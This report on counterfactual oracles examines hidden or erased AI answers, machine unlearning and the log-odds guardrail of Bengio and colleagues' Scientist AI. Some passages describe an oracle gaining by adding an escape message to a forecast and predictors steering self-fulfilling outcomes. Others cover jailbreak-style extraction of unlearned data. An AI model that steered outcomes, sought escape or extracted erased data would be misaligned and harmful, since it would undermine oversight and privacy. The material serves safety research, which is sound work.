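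## What changes when people know that an answer exists?

Even if a company makes every forecast look the same from outside, its employees may know that last night's forecast is in a file they aren't allowed to open. They can ask for it or steal it. They can guess what it says from the fact that nobody will show it to them. They can also act on a suspicion that somebody else has read it, or put the same question to another predictor. (People may also change their plans because they expect a forecast next month, but that is a separate effect, because no answer exists yet.)

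All of this behaviour starts as an existence effect, since people can't respond to a number they don't know. Some of it leads to content effects, for example when a request succeeds.

### Requests, subpoenas and theft

On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

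The public therefore knew that the evidence existed and that it mattered, but not what it was. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The same day Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. In the United States, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

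People at METR and Anthropic had read the evidence, so it was not an unread answer. But Byrne and Mowshowitz were in much the same position as an employee who hears about a hidden forecast.

A request that fails may change very little. One that succeeds before scoring is a leak, so the leak probability L depends partly on how many people know that there is something to ask for. As an illustration, suppose a hidden forecast has a 0.1% chance of leaking by accident. If 50 employees know about it, and each has an independent 0.2% chance of talking a colleague into revealing it, L rises to

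1 − 0.999 × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

That is just above 9%, the level at which the oracle described earlier would gain, on average, by adding an escape message to a good forecast.

Keeping an answer's existence secret also helps to protect its content, because people are less likely to try to steal something they doubt exists. Suppose a trader could make $1 million with the forecast, and that a break-in costs $20,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. The attempt would bring in $50,000 on average, so it would be worth making even though the trader doesn't know what the forecast is. If the trader thought there was only a 10% chance that a forecast existed, the expected return would fall to $5,000, which is less than the break-in costs.

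### When silence is bad news

People who can't get an answer may try to work it out from the refusal. The standard argument comes from two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*.

Suppose the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows their own product's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If a seller doesn't disclose quality, buyers value the product at the average quality of all products whose sellers stay silent.

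1. If every seller is silent, buyers value each product at 50. Anyone with a product better than 50 gains by proving it.
2. That leaves only products from 0 to 50 undisclosed, so buyers now value silence at 25. Sellers with products above 25 disclose.
3. The value of silence falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards zero.

In the end, only the seller of the worst product gains nothing by disclosing its quality. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers learn the quality of everything on sale without a law forcing sellers to reveal it.

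The argument assumes that disclosure is free, and that it is verifiable, since buyers would ignore claims that anyone could make up. It also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information and draw the right conclusion when the seller withholds it. The table shows, with illustrative numbers, what happens in the same market if one of these assumptions fails.

| Change to the market | Sellers who choose silence | Value that buyers put on silence |
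| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| Proving quality costs 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| One seller in ten doesn't know the quality, and buyers can't tell which | Informed sellers below about 24 | About 24 |
| A fifth of buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average | Those below about 17 | About 17 |

The row with uninformed sellers is the most relevant to hidden answers. If u is the share of sellers who don't know the quality of their product, an informed seller stays silent when the quality is below 100√u/(1 + √u). When u is one half, the cutoff is about 41, because a seller with a bad product can easily pass for an uninformed one. As u falls to zero, so does the cutoff. Silence is therefore most damaging when everybody knows that the holder has an answer.

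*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the prediction in a simple two-person laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to the other. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information, as the theory says they should at first. But the unravelling was incomplete. According to the 2015 abstract, players disclosed less often than the theory predicts because the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence.

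On average, those who withheld information predicted fairly accurately how the other player would react, and they stayed silent because it worked. Without repeated feedback, the other players remained too trusting. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

So a single refusal to show a forecast may alarm people less than it should. Employees get much more practice at interpreting these refusals if their company asks for a forecast every night. They will probably notice if bad weeks tend to follow the nights when managers withhold the forecast.

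### Why the answer is hidden

If people know that a random draw hid a counterfactual oracle's forecast, they can't learn anything about the forecast from its absence. But if managers read the forecast before deciding whether to hide it, its absence is an effect of its content, even though nobody outside their office has read it.

Such an effect can make a forecast come true. Company 20 in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment earns 6 if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose a program publishes only forecasts of 8 or more. Suppose also that employees who see no forecast expect the worst and work less, which lowers the profit to 5. If a predictor scored on every forecast wrote 5, the program would withhold the forecast and the profit would be 5, even though nobody had read it. If the predictor wrote 10.5, the program would publish the forecast, and it would also come true. Both forecasts would get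 a perfect score, so the predictor could choose which profit the company earned.

A counterfactual oracle doesn't have this choice, because its developers score it only when the draw hides its answer. Employees may still mistake the draw for a cover-up. If they do, the profit falls to 5 in every scored episode, so the oracle's best forecast becomes 5. This is an existence effect, as with the nervous suppliers.

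Managers could also use the draw as an excuse. Suppose the draw hides one forecast in ten, outsiders can't check the draw, and managers want outsiders to think well of the company. This is the same problem as the market where one seller in ten doesn't know the quality. If forecasts range from 0 to 100, managers would withhold every forecast below about 24 and blame the draw, so forecasts would be missing on about 32% of nights instead of 10%. A public draw, based for example on the national lottery's numbers, would remove the excuse and cost almost nothing.

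METR's missing evidence is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the part it could publish. The unravelling argument gives this reading only limited support, because disclosure had serious drawbacks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up risked giving others a road map.

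A company with that worry might remove a lot of evidence whichever way it pointed. Suppose a reader thinks the hidden evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that Anthropic would remove strong evidence 90% of the time and weak evidence 60% of the time. Learning of the removal should raise the reader's probability of strong evidence only from 50% to 60%. It's also unclear which way Anthropic would want people to err. Before the company's stock market debut, news of fast progress might have pleased investors but not regulators.

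METR's comments are better evidence than the redactions, because its staff had read the redacted material and based their conclusions partly on it. They also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

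An earlier report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, left readers with less to wonder about, because METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful in a published assessment, but a similar one about an oracle's hidden answer would be a leak. If a technician who has opened the file tells a friend to sell the company's shares, the friend can act on the answer without knowing the number in it.

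Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasons for refusing reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. He was drawing a conclusion about the company rather than the evidence, which people can do from a refusal whatever the hidden material contains.

### Suspicion that someone else has read it

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual enzyme system, similar in structure to the gene-editing system CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had not yet published its findings.

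The group had regularly used Anthropic's model Claude for three of those years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He was struck that Anthropic's agents had used data from the same 2022 experiment as his group, and he worried that the company had trained later models on what he had shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

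In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and that he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Knowledge of the enzymes could also have spread without Claude. A biotechnology company filed a patent in 2023 that included them, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about Mestre's work.

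The suspicion still led Mestre to start winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many scientists may now hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. OpenAI faced similar worries after it announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem, because a leading mathematician had been using the company's AI to work on the same problem for some time.

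Mestre had read Claude's replies himself and was mainly worried about the material he had typed in, so the conversations differ from an oracle's hidden forecast. But people changed their behaviour because a stored record existed and someone might have used it, and a hidden forecast could have the same effect. People who trust Anthropic can accept its denial, but outsiders can't easily check it.

A false suspicion could do more damage at a bank. Suppose depositors hear that their bank has a hidden forecast of its own chance of failure. Moving an account costs a depositor $20 in lost interest, and being caught in a run would cost $1,000, so moving is worthwhile if the chance of a run is above 2%. A depositor thinks there is a 5% chance that other customers have seen the forecast, and a 50% chance that it would make them run if they had. That makes the chance of a run 2.5%, so the depositor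 moves the money. If enough depositors reason the same way, they cause a run even though nobody has read the forecast.

Even a depositor who knows that no one has opened the file may have to withdraw their money, because the other depositors don't know this and their withdrawals can bring down the bank even if nothing has leaked. Reassuring depositors one at a time would therefore achieve little. The bank would have to convince them publicly, so that each of them knew the others had heard the same thing.

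This bank run would happen whatever the forecast was, so a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence events through its choice of forecast. The bank would still have been better off if it had never asked for a forecast.

### Asking a second oracle

Someone who can't see one oracle's answer can ask another oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid this after an erasure event. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events in which the first and second oracle's answers stay hidden. The first oracle maximizes its reward by forecasting E(F | E₁), the expected outcome when its own answer is hidden. The person asking wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when both answers are hidden. These expectations can differ if people read the second answer and react to it.

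For the company with an unread profit of 10, the profit rises to 13 when people read the second oracle's forecast of 10, as in the earlier example. If each oracle hides one answer in ten, the first oracle's best answer is therefore

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 13 = 12.7.

On an ordinary day, people read the 12.7 and the company earns 7 + 0.6 × 12.7 = 14.6. If they had kept to the rule, they would have read 10 and the company would have earned 13.

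Each extra attempt makes the first forecast worse. If people can consult a third oracle when the first two answers are hidden, the first oracle's best answer is 14.4, and with a fourth it is 15.5. As the number of allowed attempts grows, it approaches 17.5, the self-fulfilling forecast when everyone reads the answer. This happens even though no oracle in the chain gains by steering. The limit is the same however often the oracles hide their answers, as long as people sometimes get to read one.

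Breaking the rule doesn't always do harm. In an online discussion of the rule, one reader imagined a person who will succeed unless an oracle predicts failure. The second oracle learns from cases where both answers are hidden, so it correctly predicts success. The person reads this and succeeds. The first oracle then also predicts success, because the person succeeds whether or not the second answer is hidden. Breaking the rule is harmless here because publishing the correct answer doesn't change the outcome. In the company's case, publishing even an honest profit forecast of 10 raises the profit to 13.

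The same reader doubted that asking twice was much use. If two oracles each hide one answer in ten, someone who can ask both gets no answer one time in a hundred. A single oracle that hides one answer in a hundred achieves the same rate, and its forecast stays at 10. Its developers get fewer scored episodes for training, but that seems acceptable.

Another suggestion was to have the oracle assume that all later answers will be hidden too. It would then forecast for a world in which someone keeps asking and never gets a reply. If one answer in ten is hidden, five in a row would be hidden once in 100,000 times, and by then the person might be frustrated enough to behave strangely. Every forecast that people read would reflect that behaviour. Limiting the number of attempts is simpler.

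Using many similar oracles creates another problem if an oracle treats its own answer as evidence about what the others have done. It might reason that if it writes an escape message, earlier oracles probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to release this one. The condition E(F | E, y) = E(F | E), read causally, doesn't rule out this reasoning, because the oracle's message would not cause any of these events. Whether a real system would reason this way is unknown.

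People's behaviour after an erasure event matters even if they never consult another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden, because otherwise the grader has no result to compare it with. Doctors who know that an answer exists might prefer to delay the test until they can read one.

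A company can also break the rule by accident. If it asks every night for a forecast of its year-end profit, employees who miss Monday's forecast will probably read Tuesday's, which predicts the profit for the same year. The oracle then learns from a year in which people read hundreds of other forecasts, and if they respond to the latest one, its answers drift towards 17.5. One draw for the whole year would prevent this, although in some years the company would see no forecasts at all. Armstrong and O'Rorke also allow several questions in one episode, with a single draw for all of them, so the company could ask all its questions about the year on one night. If it wants a forecast every night, it would do better to ask about the next day's sales, which the grader can measure before anyone asks again.

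## What does true erasure remove, and what does it leave?

A company that no longer needs a hidden forecast can delete it so that nobody can steal it later or demand it in court. Deletion can mean anything from removing a file's name from a list to melting the disk. Even after the disk is melted, the forecast may still be recoverable if a copy exists elsewhere or the predictor can produce it again.

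### Grades of deletion

A computer keeps an index of where each file is on its disk. Ordinary deletion of a saved AI answer removes the file's entry from the index and marks its space as free. The answer itself stays on the disk until the computer overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it before then.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out stronger methods. They aim to make access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. The July 2025 public draft of the current edition, which came out that September, describes three grades of sanitization: clear, purge and destroy.

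| Method | What it does to the forecast | NIST grade | Whom it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the file's entry | Leaves it on the disk | Usually none | Someone looking through the folders |
| Overwriting | Replaces it with other data | Clear | Someone with recovery software and ordinary access to the device |
| Destroying the encryption key | Leaves it scrambled | Purge | A well-equipped laboratory, if no copy of the key survives |
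| Destroying the device | Burns, melts or dissolves it | Destroy | A well-equipped laboratory |

Overwriting is unreliable on flash memory, which most phones and laptops use. A flash drive spreads its writing over many cells so that none wears out early, and the old forecast may survive in a cell that the user's commands can't reach. In the draft's example, the user can address only 900 of a drive's 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage. Some older procedures called for as many as 39 rounds of overwriting, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. They recommend a purge or destruction instead.

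Destroying a key takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk, and leaves the scrambled forecast in place. With a 256-bit key, someone who tried a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years on average to find it, although a flaw in the encryption method could make the job far easier. This way of erasing data fails if someone has a backup of the key, or if the company saved the forecast before it turned encryption on.

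Even physical destruction can be incomplete. A bullet hole leaves parts of a disk readable in a laboratory. Devices now store data so densely that the draft recommends shredding only for the least sensitive information.

### Backups, other people's copies and deletion records

Suppose a company backs up its files every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. After the company deletes a forecast, the last backup that contains it survives for up to another 30 days, or for years if a legal hold applies. It is safer to encrypt each forecast with its own key and keep the keys out of the backups. Destroying one key then makes every encrypted copy of that forecast unreadable without affecting other files.

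Customers who rent cloud storage have no access to the physical disks, so destroying the encryption keys may be the only way they can erase their data. The keys, like the disks, may be under someone else's control. According to NIST (2025), the final edition of its guidance clarifies when relying on keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

Destroying the key doesn't affect decrypted copies of the forecast. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) points out that a company generally can't prove it has deleted data, since it could have made a secret copy. Proof may be possible in special settings, such as when the company has limited storage or the data are in quantum form. If a company has made personal data public and is asked to delete it, European law requires the company to take reasonable steps to tell others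 who process the data about the request. But a profit forecast isn't usually personal data, and people who hear about a request may not comply.

Deletion also creates records. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device that lists its serial number, the deletion method and who checked the result. The certificate helps auditors, but it also shows that there was something to delete. Garg and colleagues note that if a server stores files one after another, the gap left by a deleted file can also reveal its size and perhaps its owner. One remedy is "history-independent" storage, whose layout reveals nothing about the order of past operations. Godin and Lamontagne (2022) show in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* that such storage meets their definition of proper deletion.

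A badly designed log can reveal what was deleted. Some systems identify a deleted file by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the forecast has to be a whole number from 0 to 26, anyone who sees the log can calculate all 27 possible checksums and find the one that matches. The log should identify the forecast by a random number instead.

### What deletion can't take back

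Garg and colleagues set a demanding standard for deletion, which they call leaving no trace. They compare a world in which a user gives a company data and later asks the company to delete it with a world in which the user never contacts the company. The deletion succeeds if the company's memory and its communications with everyone else look the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds. By this standard, erasing a forecast must leave things as they would be if no machine had computed it.

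This standard prevents the company from showing the data to anyone before the deletion. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) considers that too strict for services such as a public bulletin board, where Bob may copy Alice's post before she deletes it. The paper requires only that the company's later behaviour and stored data stop depending on Alice's post, except through what the post has already led other people to do. Bob's copy can therefore stay up.

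Suppose that in March a manager opens the hidden forecast for company 20, reads the 6 and acts on it. By Armstrong and O'Rorke's formula, the profit rises from 6 to 7.8. Deleting the file in April doesn't bring the profit back down. The deletion can meet the standard of Cohen and colleagues, because the forecast's remaining influence comes only through the manager, but it can't meet the no-trace standard. The same is true if a script ordered extra stock because of the forecast.

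The company can't erase the forecast until the grader has scored it, so erasure also comes too late to change the incentives of a counterfactual oracle that values only its current score.

### Answers that survive inside a model

If a developer has trained a model on the forecast, the model may retain it after every file is gone. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. Retraining a large language model costs so much that developers usually adjust the existing weights instead. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these adjustments often hide the data without removing it.

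Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small language model facts about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. Several methods did very well on a standard test of forgetting. Another AI system then tried to extract the facts with role-play, false claims of authority and other tricks. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses revealed at least some of the facts, compared with 87.5% when no forgetting method was used. Plain questions in seven other languages revealed much less, about 3%. The percentages are rough, because they include partial leaks and because a manual check of ten responses agreed with the automatic judge on only seven.

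Longer conversations can have a similar effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge that seems gone when people ask single questions often returns in dialogue. Stronger unlearning made this less likely, but mainly by making the models' behaviour rigid.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows one way the data remain. The researchers trained a model on the private details of 400 invented people, including postcodes, and then used unlearning methods to make it forget some of them. Many such methods lower the probability of the correct answer, which can push it to the bottom of the model's ranking. When the researchers allowed only letters and digits and always picked the least likely character, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.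 This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

Old versions of a model are an even greater risk. Developers often keep them for audits, or in case an update goes wrong. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's weights before and after unlearning.

1. A model represents each token by a list of numbers. Unlearning changes the numbers for tokens in the removed text, so the comparison yields a short list of words that the text may contain.
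2. The method builds sentences from these words, and keeps those that the old model finds likely and the new one finds unlikely.

For one model with 7 billion weights, this reconstructed 90–96% of the removed samples exactly, depending on the unlearning method.

Full retraining works much better, as long as the old version is gone too. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first half of each removed passage and asked for the rest. Retrained models produced an exact match at most 1.3% of the time. The old versions did so 5–38% of the time, depending on the model and the data, and a method that used the old and new versions together did so 7.5–44% of the time. So retraining can make a leak worse if someone still has the old model.

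Unlearning can also weaken a model's general abilities and leave detectable traces. In one comparison in *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), attackers succeeded only about 9% of the time against the most secure method, but the model's average score for general abilities dropped to 35. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) shows that simple classifiers can often detect unlearning from a model's outputs, so the deletion itself has an existence effect.

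Most of these experiments first trained a model specifically on the data it would later have to forget. A forecast that appears once among billions of documents would probably leave a much fainter trace. A simple counterfactual oracle, however, can preserve its hidden forecast exactly. In the earlier example, the oracle moved its forecast for company 20 a tenth of the way from 10 toward the measured profit of 6, which gave 9.6. Anyone who knows the rule, the profit and the new forecast can work backwards:

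(9.6 − 0.1 × 6)/0.9 = 10.

A neural network with billions of weights is much harder to reverse. But a developer who has kept the weights from before the update doesn't need to reverse anything, and can run the old version on the same question again.

It may be easier to limit the forecast's effect on the model's weights in the first place than to unlearn it later. Cohen and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a family of methods that use random noise to limit how much any single record can change a model.

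### Asking the same question again

If a predictor gives identical results for identical queries, anyone who can use it can restore a deleted answer by repeating the question, even if nobody trained the predictor on that answer. Bengio and colleagues want this consistency in their 2025 design for Scientist AI, where the system starts afresh with each query. They intend this as a safety measure, because a lasting memory could let hidden goals persist between queries.

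Most commercial language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to different answers. The random numbers usually come from a program that starts from a single number, called the seed. With the same model, question, seed and computing setup, the answer should be the same.

Without the seed, short answers are still easy to recover. If a model gives a forecast of 6 in nine out of ten runs, a few reruns are enough to find out what it probably wrote before. A long text almost never comes back word for word, although the new version may well make the same points. If each of 1,000 words has an 80% chance of matching, the chance of an exact repeat is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

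To erase the content for good, a company would therefore also have to lose the model, the query or the seed. Each of these has its own difficulty:

- **The query** may be easy to guess. Anyone could think of asking what company 20 will earn this year. A query that includes 50 pages of confidential accounts is much harder to reconstruct.
- **The seed** matters only if the answer depends on chance. A predictor that always reports the same probability for the same question doesn't need one.
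- **The model** is expensive to replace, and its replacement may agree with it. Bengio and colleagues want every consistent query to have a single correct probability, which the system should approach as it gets more computing power. Another predictor with the same data and prior assumptions would then give almost the same forecast, even if the company had melted every disk that held the first one.

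An erased answer is no easier to obtain than one that no machine has ever computed, because someone with the model and the query can produce either. The main difference is that people who know about the erased answer also know that the question was worth asking.

Repeatability might shorten the time a forecast spends in storage. The company could delete the file at once and have the grader compute the forecast again when the profit is known. The content would still be recoverable, so this isn't true erasure, and it helps only if the model is harder to access than the file would have been. The company would also have to keep the same weights until then and block repeat questions. Otherwise an employee who missed the forecast because of the random draw could ask again. Reusing the original draw for every repetition would prevent this, unless someone rephrased the question.

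### Where the information goes

Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a forecast padded to 1,000 characters, or about 8,000 bits, releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules of heat. Generating the forecast takes 0.8 watt-hours, or 2,880 joules, about 10²⁰ times as much. Real devices release far more heat than the minimum when they erase a file, but still very little compared with the energy used to generate the answer.

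Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. As far as physicists know, the basic laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so the difference must pass into the surroundings, as slight changes in the motion of the atoms in the casing and the air. In principle the forecast still exists there, but recovering it would require tracking an enormous number of particles and reversing their motion, which nobody can do. Like waste heat, these traces have no effects that a predictor could foresee and exploit.

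### The four cases compared

The table below assumes that the company erases the answer soon after scoring it and that nobody reads it before then. Erasure prevents later reading and most later use by machines. It doesn't recover the electricity already used, reverse what programs did with the answer before the deletion, or make employees forget that the answer existed.

| Residual channel | Never computed | Computed and truly erased | Computed and unread | Read |
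| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine use | None | Content: only what programs did before the deletion, and any trace in a model's weights | Content: continues while programs can use the file | Content: continues while programs can use the file |
| Later reading | None | None | Content: if someone opens the file | Content: further readers may follow |
| Timing and energy | None | Existence: energy and delays. Content: if different answers leave different traces | Same as for an erased answer, plus the energy for storage | Same as for an unread answer |
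| Knowledge that an answer exists | None, unless people wrongly believe there is one | Existence: people may remember it or find a record of the deletion | Existence: people may also ask for it. Content: if they succeed | Existence: for people who haven't read it |
| Regeneration | Content: if someone asks the question for the first time | Content: if someone asks again, unless the model, query or seed is gone | Content: if someone asks again | Content: if someone asks again |

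## Which baseline should a predictor's effects be measured against?

Whether an answer counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline. The same answer may pass a safety check that compares its effects with those of leaving it unread in a file, but fail one that compares them with those of never computing it.

### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper is an unusually exact version of such a check. It uses log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

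logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The designers first choose a harmful event H, such as the system seriously reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. The system then handles each question in three steps.

1. The predictor computes an answer, q. If publishing the answer would affect the outcome, the surrounding program, called the scaffold, looks for a value that would still be the prediction after people had seen it.
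2. The same predictor estimates the probability of H twice, first supposing that the system releases q and then supposing that it outputs "noprediction".
3. The scaffold calculates the increase in log-odds,

   Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, noprediction),

   where Q is the predictor's probability and c is the context, such as the question and perhaps earlier questions. If Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers set, people see "noprediction".

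Log-odds make the check stricter about rare disasters than about likely ones. With α = 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of 1.10 in log-odds, but release one that raised it from 50% to 70%, an increase of 0.85.

Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative option, because people who get no prediction do nothing by default. They add that if withholding is risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis. Suppose a dam's control software opens the gates only when it receives a flood forecast. If the harm H is a flood, the formula includes the danger of withholding the forecast, but if H is a cyberattack, the guardrail might withhold the forecast to prevent the attack and let the valley flood.

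### Many small releases

A thousand slightly risky answers may add up to a large risk, so besides checking each answer, the 2026 paper compares the whole deployment with constant abstention, a policy of answering "noprediction" to every question. This comparison uses the probabilities that an ideal, honest reasoner would assign given the same data, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own danger. The predictor counts as dangerous if the deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold.

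Suppose that each of 500 releases raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far below an α of 1. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which takes the probability from 0.1% to about 13%. A company that wanted to limit the total to 1 could allow each release an increase of 0.002. Bengio and colleagues mention such budgets, but they treat the safety of the whole sequence as something developers must check or assume, since it doesn't follow from checking each answer.

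### The risk that cancels

Both comparisons use "noprediction" as the baseline, but the system may already have computed an answer by the time it outputs "noprediction". If it also logs the answer, any danger from the log is present whether or not people see the answer, so subtracting the baseline leaves that danger out of the measured effect.

Suppose the probability of a certain disaster is 0.001 if no machine computes the answer, 0.004 if the system computes and logs the answer but withholds it, and 0.005 if the system releases it. The log-odds are −6.91, −5.52 and −5.29. Releasing the answer raises them by 0.22 compared with withholding it, but by 1.61 compared with never computing it. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail releases the answer, but it would reject the answer if its baseline were "never computed".

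This is one reading of the design. Bengio and colleagues don't specify whether the system keeps a log of withheld answers. If it deletes them immediately, the probability of disaster after withholding might be only 0.0012. The increase from releasing the same answer would then be 1.43, and the guardrail would withhold it. So a company with a leaky log would get more answers past its guardrail than a company that deletes carefully, even though its answers are no safer.

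The cancellation is correct because the answer already exists when the guardrail runs, and withholding it can't undo the computation. A risk that is the same either way shouldn't affect the choice between releasing the answer and withholding it. But a small Δ doesn't show that the whole process is nearly harmless. In the example with the log, even withholding the answer leaves the log-odds 1.39 higher than if no machine had computed it, so neither option would meet a limit of 1 measured from that baseline. Only an earlier decision could meet it, such as not running the predictor on that question or not keeping the result.

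An earlier check would also have a drawback, because the predictor would have to produce harm estimates for it. The existing guardrail already produces two for every answer. If the system logs these estimates beside the answers, a thief can sort the file by Δ and read the most dangerous entries first.

The cancellation can also occur when the baseline is constant abstention. That policy fixes what people see, but its definition doesn't specify whether the predictor still computes answers. If it does, the risk from the entire archive is present on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If nobody runs the predictor under constant abstention, that risk counts against the deployment.

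Nobody would know the exact probability of harm after withholding. If it could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.004, Δ could range from 1.21 to 0.22, so it could fall on either side of the threshold of 1. Heitzig suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm probabilities instead of a single estimate, and adding a third option, to defer the decision. That would at least show the operators that the verdict depends on what happens to the log.

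### Training without a stake in the outcome

A hidden answer gives a predictor an incentive to steer only if the answer's consequences can improve its score. The 2026 design tries to break that link during training, which is a good reply to the worry about logs, at least where steering is concerned. The paper calls this property consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers cause, or because of what anyone predicts or wants them to cause.

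The predictor may still forecast consequences. Developers can train it to estimate how a market would react to its own price forecast, and penalise bad estimates, as long as they don't reward it for causing a particular reaction. This differs from consequence-blindness, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses to mean that a predictor never takes its own influence into account. Consequence-blindness is hard even to define, because a predictor's influence can run through readers, other AI systems, or which questions people ask next and how many.

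The formal version of consequence-invariance uses the reshufflings of the future described earlier, such as swapping heads and tails for future coin flips. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The probability of a step up equals whatever the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number up or down without making any errors.

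Swapping up and down turns position 3 into position −3, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives a 75% chance of a step up at 3 must give a 75% chance of a step down at −3. To steer the number to 5 from both positions, it would have to forecast a 75% chance of a step up at both, which breaks the symmetry. Steering toward 0 from both sides doesn't break it, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged, so the symmetry rules out only some steering.

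A finished predictor may also lack the symmetry, because the paper requires it only of the training process. Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this to C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice.

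They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The example is deliberately rough, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

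The reply largely rules out a trained incentive for this predictor to steer through residual channels, because its training data are fixed before it answers anyone, so a leaked answer can't improve its training score. The leak thresholds worked out earlier for the bank run and the escape message apply to a counterfactual oracle, which is graded after the outcome is known, not to this design. The conclusion depends on developers following the rule, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to verify from a predictor's behaviour whether they do.

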